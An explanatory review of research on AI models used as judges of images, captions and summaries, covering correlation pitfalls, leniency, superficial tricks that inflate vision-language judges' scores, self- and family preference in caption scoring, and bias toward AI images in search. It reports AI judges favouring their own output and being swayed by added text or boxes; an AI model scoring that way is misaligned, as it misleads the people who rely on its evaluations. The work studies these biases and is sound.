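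The reasoning also showed what each model took a sketch to depict. The models matched people's description at least partly in 65% of cases. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 when they named the subject correctly and at 0.43 when they got it wrong. The correlation was highest, at 0.55, for sketches whose subject people couldn't agree on. So agreement with people's ratings hardly depends on recognising the subject. These correlations don't show whether a model gives higher marks to drawings it can name, as GPT-4o may have done.

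### Why did GPT-4o do worse?

Newer models are the obvious explanation, but only part of it. GPT-5.4 Mini is nearly two years newer than GPT-4o, and its 0.29 for sketches falls within GPT-4o's range of 0.13 to 0.44. (It is a small, cheap model, so this is no sign that OpenAI's best models have stood still.)

Agreement also depends on the pictures, as GPT-4o's results in other studies show. When Parthasarathy and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of AI images from 14 generators, its overall preferences correlated with people's at 0.46. On the creativity of design sketches, its ratings correlated with those of two experts at only 0.11 and 0.18, though the experts hardly agreed with each other either. Images from different generators and prompts differ in many obvious ways, whereas Rondini and colleagues' 1,000 drawings were all simple pencil-style sketches, with finer differences that are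 harder to rank.

The wording of the task is a weaker explanation. Orwig and Beaty asked for a single creativity rating and, for the sketches, told the models to focus on the originality of the idea. Of GPT-4o's five ratings, originality is the closest match to that task, and it had the lowest correlation. GPT-4o should also have benefited from averaging, since it rated each drawing 30 times while the newer models rated each picture once. Running Gemini 3 Flash on the same 1,000 drawings would be the simplest way to separate the remaining explanations.

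### How a good correlation can hide a missing gap

Suppose people give two human drawings scores of 3 and 5, and two AI drawings scores of 1 and 3. Judge D gives the same scores as people but adds two points to every AI drawing. Judge E gives every human drawing a 4 and every AI drawing a 2.

| | People | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human drawing | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second human drawing | 5 | 5 | 4 |
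| First AI drawing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second AI drawing | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Gap (human minus AI) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Judge D ranks the drawings perfectly within each set, but its scores show none of the quality gap between the sets. Judge E's scores reproduce that gap exactly but don't distinguish good human drawings from bad ones. The two judges have the same overall correlation despite these opposite faults.

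With a smaller gap, the correlation is even less help. Take two equally large sets of works with the same spread of human ratings, and a judge like D that copies people's ratings within each set but removes the gap between them. Its correlation with people across all the works is

1 / √(1 + d²/4)

where d is people's gap divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) within each set. In the example, d is 2 and the correlation is 0.71. If d is 0.5, the correlation is 0.97. A judge could thus wipe out a gap of half a standard deviation and still appear to agree with people almost perfectly.

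Orwig and Beaty calculated their correlations separately for AI images and for sketches, so readers can't tell from them whether a judge favoured one source over the other. Adding the same number of points to every AI image's score would not change any of the correlations.

### Has anyone put both kinds of work on one scale?

The average scores in the same study look like strong evidence of source bias. On a five-point scale, people gave the AI images an average of 2.39 and the human sketches 2.95. Every model scored the AI images higher than people did, with averages from 2.67 to 3.63, and the sketches lower, with averages from 1.79 to 2.19. People's scores favoured the sketches by 0.56 points, while each model's favoured the AI images by at least 0.48, so every model differed from people by more than a point.

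However, that subtraction works only if people rated both sets on the same scale, and they didn't. Different raters scored the two sets under different instructions, which Orwig and Beaty acknowledge makes direct comparison difficult. The human scores for the sketches had also gone through a statistical model and then been converted to the 1-to-5 scale. Such a conversion can place the average near the midpoint whatever marks the raters gave, so it may account for some of the models' apparent harshness.

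The prompts also told the models who had made the pictures, describing one set as AI-generated and the other as drawn by "various people". The models may have responded to those descriptions as well as to the pictures. The sets also differed in style, with polished AI images and sparse human line drawings. Orwig and Beaty think the models penalised simplicity, which fits the models' comments about quality in their reasoning. A polished human painting might have done as well as the AI images.

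Orwig and Beaty also connect the result to self-preference, but none of the six models made the images. Only GPT-5.4 Mini shares a developer with DALL-E 3, and the other five models also rated DALL-E 3's pictures too highly, so a preference for images from the same developer can't be the main cause.

Rondini and colleagues avoided these problems. They had the same people rate human and AI drawings of a similar kind, on one scale and without labels, and gave GPT-4o the same task. This design is much better suited to detecting source bias, although the study tested only one AI judge.

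### Beauty ratings that run too high

A good correlation can hide leniency as well. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, found a nearly pure case. They took 347 photographs that 511 people had rated for beauty from 1 to 9 and put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The line that best predicts the models' average rating from people's is

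AI rating = 0.97 × human rating + 1.36

A photograph that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. Because the slope is so close to 1, the differences between photographs stayed almost the same size, and the models' ratings were all higher by a similar amount. Even so, the models' average was closer to the human average than an individual person's rating typically was.

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) found a less harmless version with faces. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok gave higher attractiveness ratings than 2,513 people did and also used a narrower range. The models may still put faces in roughly the human order, but with smaller differences between them. (QOVES, the company that ran the study, sells personalised beauty advice.)

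Abe and colleagues examined whether similar beauty ratings went with similar reactions, and found that the emotions mostly matched. In both people and models, joy and satisfaction went with higher beauty ratings, and disgust and disappointment with lower ones. Awe was one exception. It was strongly associated with beauty in the models but had no significant relation to it in people.

The models' reports of bodily sensations hardly matched people's. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen when looking at beautiful photographs, and no other part of the body showed a significant correlation with beauty. The models mostly showed no such link and instead reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures. The method may explain part of the mismatch, because people clicked on a picture of a body while the models gave numbers for seven named parts. Abe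 and colleagues also point to one of Anthropic's training principles, which discourages answers that imply having a body. That could apply to Claude, but GPT-4o and Gemini also differed from people.

The models have no bodies, so it would be odd to treat their answers as reports of bodily sensations. But they came close to people's average beauty ratings without reproducing this part of the human response. A judge doesn't seem to need the same reactions as people to give similar scores, at least for ordinary photographs.

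### Anatomy and other separate qualities

An AI judge can also agree with people about which picture is better overall but fail on particular qualities. Parthasarathy and colleagues had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of AI images on six qualities, including style, anatomy and whether the requested objects were present, and then overall. GPT-4o agreed with people most about the objects (a correlation of 0.50) and least about style (0.34). These figures probably understate its agreement with people in general, because only one person rated each pair, and one person's opinion can differ from most people's.

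The researchers' ratings of most of these qualities correlated with their overall verdict. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were much more weakly related to each other. This might not be the shortcoming that Parthasarathy and colleagues take it to be. People who like a picture often give it high marks for everything, as Rondini and colleagues' raters did, and a judge that rates anatomy separately from style could be following the instructions.

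A simpler test used anatomy, where the right answer is less open to dispute. The team used a 3D model of the human body to make pictures of people, half with normal joint positions and half with impossible ones. A human evaluator correctly sorted 78.2% of a sample. GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, when guessing would give 50%. The models often rejected normal bodies in energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable estimates but judged the pictures no more accurately. A model with extra training on such pictures reached only 57.6%.

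These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the failure suggests how a judge could overrate AI work without preferring it. Image generators sometimes draw impossible bodies. If people mark those pictures down and the judge doesn't detect the fault, it will score them too high.

### Changes that should not affect the score

A judge can also respond to things it should ignore. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight vision-language models score how well 500 DALL-E 3 images matched their instructions. They then altered the images in ways that didn't affect the match, such as brightening them, adding a black border or drawing boxes around objects, and had the models score them again.

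Writing the instruction on the picture itself was the most reliable trick, raising the average scores of all eight judges for every type of image. For indoor scenes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 1.64 with the instruction written on the picture, and from 1.14 to 2.05 with boxes drawn around objects. Changing the brightness had smaller and less consistent effects, raising GPT-4o's average by 13.7% for indoor scenes but lowering it by 2.2% for pictures of people.

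Hwang and colleagues describe the judges as "consistently inflating scores", which is too strong for some of them. GPT-4o's average rose in 23 of 34 combinations of image type and change, compared with about 17 if its scores had moved up or down at random. The percentages also look large partly because the starting scores were so low. GPT-4.1-mini's 11.1% rise for brightened animal pictures was only 0.11 points.

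Still, some of the effects are large, and a warning in the prompt did little to reduce them. A black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 10.4% with the ordinary prompt and by 10.1% when the prompt told it to disregard superficial changes. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the rise to 7.4%. Comparing pictures in pairs didn't solve the problem either. For several types of image, altering the losing set was enough to make it win.

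All of these pictures came from an AI, so the experiment can't reveal source bias. But it shows that a judge may reward a surface feature when the instructions ask about something else. If human and AI works differ in that feature, the judge will appear to favour one source.

### When the judge has learned to reward beauty

Some AI judges are reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pictures and then use to train image generators by scoring their output. They are built for a narrower task than models like GPT-4o. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' comparison, a reward model called PickScore predicted people's overall preferences slightly better than GPT-4o did (0.50 against 0.46).

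Reward models have trouble judging images when someone wants a picture that most people would find ugly. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to ask for features such as poor lighting, a lack of detail or a bleak mood. Image generators drew pictures from both versions, and the reward models then had to choose which picture better fitted the rewritten description.

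HPSv3, a recent reward model, chose correctly only 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Difficulty with the long descriptions is unlikely to be the reason. BLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text and has no training in taste, got 96.5% right. ImageReward, which developers built from BLIP by training it on human preferences, got 76.2%. GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model, got 85.3%. So the fault seems to come from training a model to reward what people usually like, and a general AI judge need not share it. (The correct answers themselves came from another AI model, but its choices agreed well with people's in a check.)

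The same reward models gave low scores to real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while ordinary pictures from Google's Nano Banana averaged 12.1. Guo and colleagues also tested about 10,000 real artworks, which scored significantly lower than AI images and in some cases lower than the output of very early generators.

The models scored the artworks and the AI images on the same scale, but there are no human ratings to compare with those scores. To establish source bias, the same people would have to rate both kinds of picture, and they might also prefer many of the AI images. HPSv3 was also trained mostly on photographs and AI images, so it has had little training on paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the low scores, they make generators less likely to produce such styles. That is a good objection to using the scores in training, but it doesn't show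 that the models score art lower because people made it.

### Can an AI judge stand in for an expert?

*AI Judges in Design*, an engineering paper by Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, tested whether AI judges could replace experts in rating hand-drawn design sketches. Two experts and three trained novices had rated the main collection of 934 milk frother sketches from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality.

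Most of the AI judges received nine examples, each a written description of a design with a rating that both experts agreed on. The examples covered the whole rating scale and did not appear in the test. Edwards and colleagues then compared every judge with each expert on nine measures, including correlation, average error and whether the two picked the same top designs. On most measures, a judge passed if its agreement with an expert was no more than 20% worse than the experts' agreement with each other.

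One of the nine was an equivalence test. Failing to find a difference proves little, so this kind of test requires evidence that the average difference is within a limit the researchers chose beforehand, in this case one point in either direction. A judge counts as equivalent only if the data rule out both an average difference above +1 and one below −1, which are tested separately.

The best judge was usually one of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 or o3. In the run with full results for creativity, o3's ratings correlated with the second expert's at 0.26, while the two experts' ratings correlated at 0.21. Its average error against that expert was 1.08 points, compared with 1.26 between the experts. By these measures, o3 agreed with the second expert better than the first did, but the two experts agreed little with each other. Against the first expert, o3 passed only four of the nine tests.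 On usefulness, where the experts agreed most, no AI judge averaged more than 3.67 passes out of nine against either expert, and the trained novices did no better.

The sketches carried handwritten notes, and the AI judges' agreement with the experts may have come largely from these. For uniqueness, a version of GPT-4o that saw only the notes passed an average of 8.67 tests out of nine against the second expert. Drawing quality was the exception, as GPT-4o judged it well from the picture alone, without any examples.

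The creativity results also bear on what examples teach a judge. Without examples, GPT-4o's creativity ratings were on average 1.88 points higher than the first expert's. With nine examples and the sketch's notes, the difference fell to 0.56, but the correlation barely moved, from 0.11 to 0.10. Against the second expert, the difference fell from 1.68 to 0.35 and the correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19. The examples had taught GPT-4o how high to mark, but not which sketches the experts found more creative. (In a smaller set of sketches of phone holders, correlations for uniqueness did rise a little.)

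On the 1,000 drawings, by contrast, giving GPT-4o four examples, one from each group, raised its correlations sharply. The milk frothers had no such groups, so this difference supports the suspicion that GPT-4o had learned to mark down a type of drawing. However, the milk frother examples were descriptions without pictures, which may have taught it less.

Equivalence on its own is a weak standard. One of the trained novices passed the equivalence test against the first expert even though their creativity ratings had a correlation of −0.05. The novice's average was close enough to the expert's, and the test doesn't measure whether two people favour the same sketches. Edwards and colleagues therefore also measured correlation, which captures this but misses differences in average ratings.

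A one-point margin could also hide a large bias for or against AI work. Suppose half of the sketches came from an AI, and a judge matched the expert exactly except that it added 1.8 points to every AI sketch. Its overall average would be only 0.9 points too high, so with enough sketches it would pass. Researchers could catch such a judge by directly comparing its score gap between human and AI work with the gap that people see, using a margin well below that gap.

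## Do models that judge images or captions favour machine-made ones?

Vision-language models tend to favour captions they wrote themselves. Few studies have checked whether they also favour pictures from their own developer's image generator. Those studies found little sign of it, but most checked only in passing. The best evidence that models favour machine-made pictures in general comes from image search, where some models ranked AI images above matching photographs.

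### Twelve models score one another's captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (April 2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues at Keio University had 12 vision-language models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100 for how well they covered the important parts of the image. It scored them once with human captions of the same image for reference and once without, which gave 1,296,000 scores across the 12 models.

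The raw scores are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 on a scale converted to 0–1, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. Gemini may favour its own captions, score all captions more generously, or write good captions that deserve high marks. Koyama and colleagues try to correct for the last two possibilities with a measure called the philautia score, after the Greek word for self-love.

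The table gives an invented example with three models, X, Y and Z. The first number in each cell is the average score that a judge gave to one model's captions, and the next two are the results of the two steps that follow.

| Captions by | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 → 1.22 → 1.41 | 50 → 0.71 → −0.71 | 90 → 0.71 → −0.71 |
| Y | 70 → 0 → 0.27 | 50 → 0.71 → 1.07 | 80 → −1.41 → −1.34 |
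| Z | 60 → −1.22 → −0.61 | 20 → −1.41 → −0.80 | 90 → 0.71 → 1.41 |

The first step standardises each judge's column by subtracting that judge's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores, which puts strict and generous judges on the same scale. Z gave X's captions 90 and X gave them 80, but the 80 is further above X's average (1.22 standard deviations) than the 90 is above Z's (0.71).

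All three judges still place X's captions above average, which suggests that the captions are good. The second step removes this shared preference by standardising each row in the same way. The resulting scores show how much more or less favourably each judge rates a model's captions than the other judges do. The philautia scores are on the diagonal, where judge and captioner are the same: 1.41, 1.07 and 1.41. Y has a positive score even though it gave its own captions the same mark as X's, because the other two judges rated Y's captions less favourably.

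*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies similar logic to medical answers, comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. A Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet the model ranked them higher than the other judges did, which counting how often a judge puts itself first would not have shown.

### Every model favoured its own captions

All 12 philautia scores were positive, both with and without the human captions for reference. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation. The table shows seven of the models.

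| Model | With human captions for reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The direction of these scores is more informative than their size. With 12 judges, no score can exceed √11, or about 3.32, and a judge reaches that limit whenever the other 11 agree exactly and it rates the captions even slightly higher. InternVL's 3.02 therefore shows that it was a clear outlier in rating its own captions, but not how many extra points it gave them. The invented example has the same problem. X and Z both end up with 1.41, although after the first step X rated its own captions only about half a standard deviation higher than the other judges did, and Z about two.

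One outlier judge can also distort another's score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have the weakest self-preference in the table, but LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so harshly (−3.25) that the differences between the other judges shrank to almost nothing by comparison. When Koyama and colleagues removed LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. GPT-4o's low score seems more trustworthy, and the researchers single it out as having relatively little self-preference.

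Human reference captions did not reliably reduce the bias. Across 11 of the models, the average philautia score was 1.75 with the references and 1.48 without them. I wouldn't conclude that the references made judges more biased, because they may have led the other judges to agree more closely, and the same amount of favour would then produce a higher score.

Some of this favour may come from a model making the same mistake twice. Gemini described a picture of some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual mark, but Gemini gave it 1.00, the maximum. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and then gave its own caption 0.94. If a model sees beehives when it writes the caption, it will probably see them again when it checks the caption against the picture. The mark would then be too high more because the model misread the picture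 than because it prefers its own style. Koyama and colleagues themselves suspect that judges favour text they would have been likely to write.

### Do judges favour their relatives?

Nine of the 12 preferences among the four models built on Qwen were positive, the second-highest count for any of the 495 possible groups of four models. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time if each preference were a coin toss.

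The LLaVA models show more clearly how related models might come to agree. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, reuses the part of the older model that connects its image processing to its language model, along with some of its training data. Without references, LLaVA-1.5 favoured LLaVA-NeXT's captions more than LLaVA-NeXT itself did, with a preference score of 1.40 compared with 1.09. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured the captions of another successor, LLaVA-OneVision (1.30).

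But similar preferences appeared between models from different companies. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, and InternVL2.5 favoured Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision. Koyama and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data or similar designs may explain this, but they can't check because the makers of the commercial models don't disclose enough about them. Knowing which company made each model is therefore not a reliable way to tell which models will favour each other.

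Evidence from text also supports family preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate this bias and finds that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families. Self-preference was less consistent. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. The effects were small, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 points apart, so a bias of that size could change which scored higher.

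A family average that includes the judge's marks for its own output can mislead, because strong self-preference alone would raise the average. The family figure in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* has this problem, so it can't show whether the preference extends to other models in the family. Koyama and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only preferences between different models.

### What the caption scores cannot show

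The philautia score compares AI judges only with each other, so any bias they all share cancels out. Suppose every judge in the invented example gave all three models' captions 10 points more than people would. The extra points would raise every raw score but leave the standardised scores unchanged.

AI judges share some strong biases. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) compares AI judges' choices with those of human experts. Some of its tests pair an answer that contains images with one that contains only text. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with images, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text. Most of the other judges also favoured answers with images. Comparing these judges only with one another would hide much of this bias, because most of them share it.

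Related judges cause a milder version of the same problem. If the four Qwen-based models favour one another, each raises the average that the others' self-preference is measured against, so all four look less biased than they are.

The experiment also can't show whether the judges prefer AI captions to human ones. Koyama and colleagues had 45,000 human captions of the same images, but used them only as references, so the judges never scored them. A natural next step would be to add people as a thirteenth captioner and have human raters score all the captions. Without human ratings, we also can't rule out that a judge was right about its own captions and the other 11 were wrong, although it would be odd for this to be true of all 12 models.

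A caption is text, and some judges of captions may pay little attention to the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) measured how far a judge lowers its score for a written answer when an unrelated picture replaces the right one. On its scale, 1 means the score always falls to the minimum and 0 means it never falls. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.90, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.28. Both were among the 12 judges of captions. A judge like Qwen may be responding mostly to the wording, so its preferences among captions are weak evidence of how it would judge pictures.

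In a smaller check with answers from three models, Lee and colleagues also found that judges tended to score their own written answers about images more highly. This extends the finding beyond captions, but not to pictures.

### Does a panel of judges remove the bias?

Koyama and colleagues also combined several judges into a panel called Pomms. A program chose the members and weighted them so that the panel's scores would match human ratings of captions as closely as possible. Their preferred version combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2.

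The panel's preference scores for the 12 models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, while the individual judges' scores for their own captions ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. Much of this apparent improvement follows from how the score works. It measures how far a judge departs from the average judge, and a panel of five judges will usually be close to that average, even if all the judges share a serious bias.

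Agreement with people is a better test, and the panel's results on it are mixed. Koyama and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order the same works and equals 100 when the orders match. On one collection of captions, the panel scored 56.4 and GPT-4o alone scored 56.1, but the panel had an advantage because the researchers had set its weights using other captions from that collection. On a second collection, the panel scored 59.0 and GPT-4o scored 61.5.

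A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2 did slightly better than GPT-4o alone on both collections (56.6 and 62.7). Its overall philautia score was 0.45, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 without Eagle2 scored 1.31, which is worse than GPT-4o alone. So a panel can reduce the influence of any one judge's favouritism with little loss of accuracy, but its members need to be chosen carefully, and running them all costs more than running one.

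### Pictures from the judge's own developer

In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu and colleagues don't report whether judges favour their own developer's pictures, but their data could be used to test this. The pictures come from several generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Imagen and Gemini models, and the judges include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three human experts compared each pair of pictures without knowing which models had made them. A researcher could check whether GPT-5 chose GPT-Image-1's pictures more often than the experts did, and whether Gemini did the same for Google's.

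The separate results for "same-model pairs" cover pairs in which one generator made both pictures, regardless of who made the judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 70.4% of these pairs and on 79.7% of pairs from different generators. The higher figure is not evidence against favouritism, because pictures from different generators probably differ more in quality and are easier to compare.

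The way Hu and colleagues selected the pairs would also hide some biases that the AI judges share. Before any expert saw the pictures, nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This was a sensible way to remove easy cases, but it would also have removed any pair where nearly all the judges preferred a picture that people disliked.

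*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) provides a more direct check. AI models added effects such as rain and snow to images, and AI judges decided whether the results were realistic. The three judges together accepted 86.7% of the rain scenes and 85.8% of the snow scenes that Google's Gemini had edited, while Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge accepted only 65.0% of each. The paper suggests that Gemini may judge its own edits harshly.

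A simpler explanation is that Gemini was strict with all the edits. It accepted 43.8% of the edited pictures, compared with 75.9% for Claude and 72.2% for GPT-4o. Its acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points below the three judges' average overall, and about 21 or 22 points below it for edits by its own developer, Google. So it seems to have treated Google's edits much like the others. GPT-4o showed no favour towards OpenAI's edits either, and the ranking of the four editing methods stayed the same when the researchers excluded each judge's verdicts on its own company's edits.

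*IGenBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated infographics, similarly compares three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and GLM-4.5V (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI). The paper reports that Gemini gave Google's generators lower scores than the other judges did, and takes this as a sign that it didn't favour them. But Gemini also gave the lowest scores to rivals such as GPT-Image-1.5 and Qwen-Image, so its low scores for Google's generators don't show whether it favoured them.

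The rankings are better evidence. The three judges ranked the ten generators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. Gemini ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 third, one place higher than OpenAI's own judge did. Strong favouritism would probably have produced more disagreement, though a small bonus for a company's own generator could leave the order unchanged when the generators' scores are far apart.

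A judge can overrate its own company's image generator and still rank a competitor's first. In the picture-combining test by Zheng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 88.8% and Google's Nano Banana Pro 85.1%. People might have scored the two further apart, so the result rules out only a bias strong enough to put Google's generator first.

Human ratings would settle such questions, and one of these studies, *WorldGenBench* (2025), uses them. It compares GPT-4o's scores with those of human raters separately for each of six image generators, and finds correlations between 0.70 and 0.91. These correlations alone couldn't show whether GPT-4o scored one generator's pictures too generously. But the paper also reports that GPT-4o's scores were close to the human scores along the whole scale, which would not have happened if one generator had received a large bonus.

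These checks make it unlikely that the judges tested strongly prefer the developer's own pictures, but the checks could easily have missed a weak preference. None of the studies compared the AI pictures with human-made ones, so they can't show whether judges favour machine-made work in general.

### Image search and "invisible relevance bias"

Researchers have studied that wider preference mostly in search engines. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), Dai and colleagues coined the term "source bias" after finding that text search models ranked passages written by language models above human passages with the same meaning.

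*Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to pictures. The experiment is now old, and it tested image search models rather than AI judges. A search model estimates how well a picture matches a written query, usually by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring how similar they are, whereas an AI judge is asked which picture is better.

Xu and colleagues needed AI pictures that matched the search queries no better than real photographs did. They started with two collections of photographs, where each photograph had five captions written by people. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one description, and Stable Diffusion XL made several pictures from it. The researchers kept the picture most similar to the original photograph. They then mixed the AI pictures with the photographs and used the original captions as search queries.

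Five people checked whether the match was fair. In the first collection, they judged the photograph more relevant to the query in 46.25% of cases and the AI picture in 13.75%, with no difference in the rest. An accurate search model should therefore have favoured the photographs slightly, if anything. Three of the models gave very different results on that collection:

| Search model | Matching photograph came first | Matching AI picture came first |
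|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

FLAVA very strongly favoured AI pictures, but BEIT-3 showed no preference for them in the top result. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias "widely exists" in search models, which is fair for the models they tested, since most favoured AI pictures to some degree. But the variation shows that a model can learn to match text with pictures without acquiring much of this bias.

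The AI pictures may have had an advantage because Stable Diffusion XL generated them from a description that contained the search queries, whereas the photographs existed before anyone described them. An AI picture might therefore show the captioned objects in a more typical way, and people who were asked about relevance might not notice. Xu and colleagues found that the models retrieved the right picture about as easily from a collection of only AI pictures as from one of only photographs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

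Their explanation is that AI pictures carry a hidden signal. They trained a search model to stop favouring AI pictures and recorded how its numerical representation of each picture changed. The changes were similar even for pictures of very different things. When they applied the reverse of this change to photographs, a 10.35% advantage for the AI pictures became a 17.85% advantage for the photographs. So a shared feature of AI pictures that people can't see seems to raise their scores.

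The bias grew when Xu and colleagues included more AI pictures in a search model's training data. They warn of a vicious circle in which search engines promote AI pictures, developers collect those pictures for training, and the next search models favour them even more. The corrective training could break the circle. It almost eliminated the AI pictures' advantage when the researchers applied it to half of the eligible pairs of pictures, but it gave the photographs a huge advantage when they applied it to all of them. *Generative Ghost* (2025) found the same bias with videos, and it also grew with more AI-generated training data.

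This could matter for AI judges because some of them share parts with search models. Four of the 12 models in the caption experiment, including LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, process images with CLIP, a widely used model that learned to match pictures with text. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP's representations of text are closer to AI images than to real ones. This was true to some extent even when the text didn't describe the image.

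It is unknown whether the bias affects a judge's verdict. The language model built on CLIP could simply not use the signal, and judging beauty or originality is very different from judging relevance. In Rondini and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave its lowest marks to the unaided AI drawings, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for images from Stable Diffusion XL.

### No one has tested a model on its own pictures and people's

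No published study seems to have had one system both make pictures and judge them against human-made ones. So we don't know whether an AI judge would prefer its own pictures to a person's when people consider the two equally good.

Such a test is now quite practical because *PainterBench* already has human ratings of drawings by people and by models that can also view images. Each model could rate all the drawings without being told who made them. Researchers could then compare its ratings of its own drawings, other models' drawings and human drawings with the ratings people gave.

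## Can a model tell which works are its own, and does that make it favour them?

Every model in the caption experiment favoured its own captions, but nobody asked the models which captions they had written. If judges favour their own work because they recognise it, removing the authors' names won't prevent the bias, and the bias should get worse as models get better at identifying their own output.

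The evidence is mixed. Training a model to pick out its own texts can make it favour them, but models without that training often claim whichever text they rate highest as their own. When a text was written by a model from one of the three biggest American developers, the newest models can usually name the developer. There seems to be no published test of whether models can recognise pictures they made.

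### Three models and 2,000 news articles

The debate began when Panickssery and colleagues used news summaries to test for self-preference. Half of their 2,000 articles came from a BBC collection with one-sentence human-written summaries, and half came from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the summaries are a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries in the same formats. The researchers matched the punctuation and opening capitals to those of the human summaries so that these details wouldn't reveal the author.

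In the pairwise test, each model received an article and two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. It had to identify its own summary in one prompt and choose the summary it preferred in another. The table shows the average probability each model gave to its own summary, and guessing would produce 0.5.

| Model | Recognition, BBC | Preference, BBC | Recognition, CNN/Daily Mail | Preference, CNN/Daily Mail |
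|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Only GPT-4 was clearly better than chance at recognising its own summaries in both collections. GPT-3.5 picked other authors' summaries slightly more often than its own on CNN/Daily Mail, and Llama 2 was barely better than chance. All three were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones, and they also favoured their own most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

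The models did worse when they saw one summary at a time and had to say whether they had written it. Llama 2 gave "yes" a probability of about 0.72 whoever the author was. GPT-3.5's average was at least 0.77 for every author, and GPT-4's was at most 0.20. These differences mostly reflect each model's general tendency to answer yes or no. After the researchers adjusted for that tendency, only GPT-4 showed much ability to tell the authors apart.

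### How good were the human summaries?

The preference over human summaries is hard to interpret because nobody checked how good those summaries were. Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 people with humanities degrees to compare the models' summaries with each other, but didn't show them the human summaries. The raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by much more than that, which is good evidence that it overrated them relative to those of other models.

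Those summaries may have been easy to beat. In one CNN example from the paper, the highlights open with a driver who thought he was going to die, and only the last line mentions that a bridge had collapsed. That order might draw people into the article, but someone who wanted a summary could reasonably prefer GPT-4's. So the strongest preference in the experiment could be partly or wholly correct.

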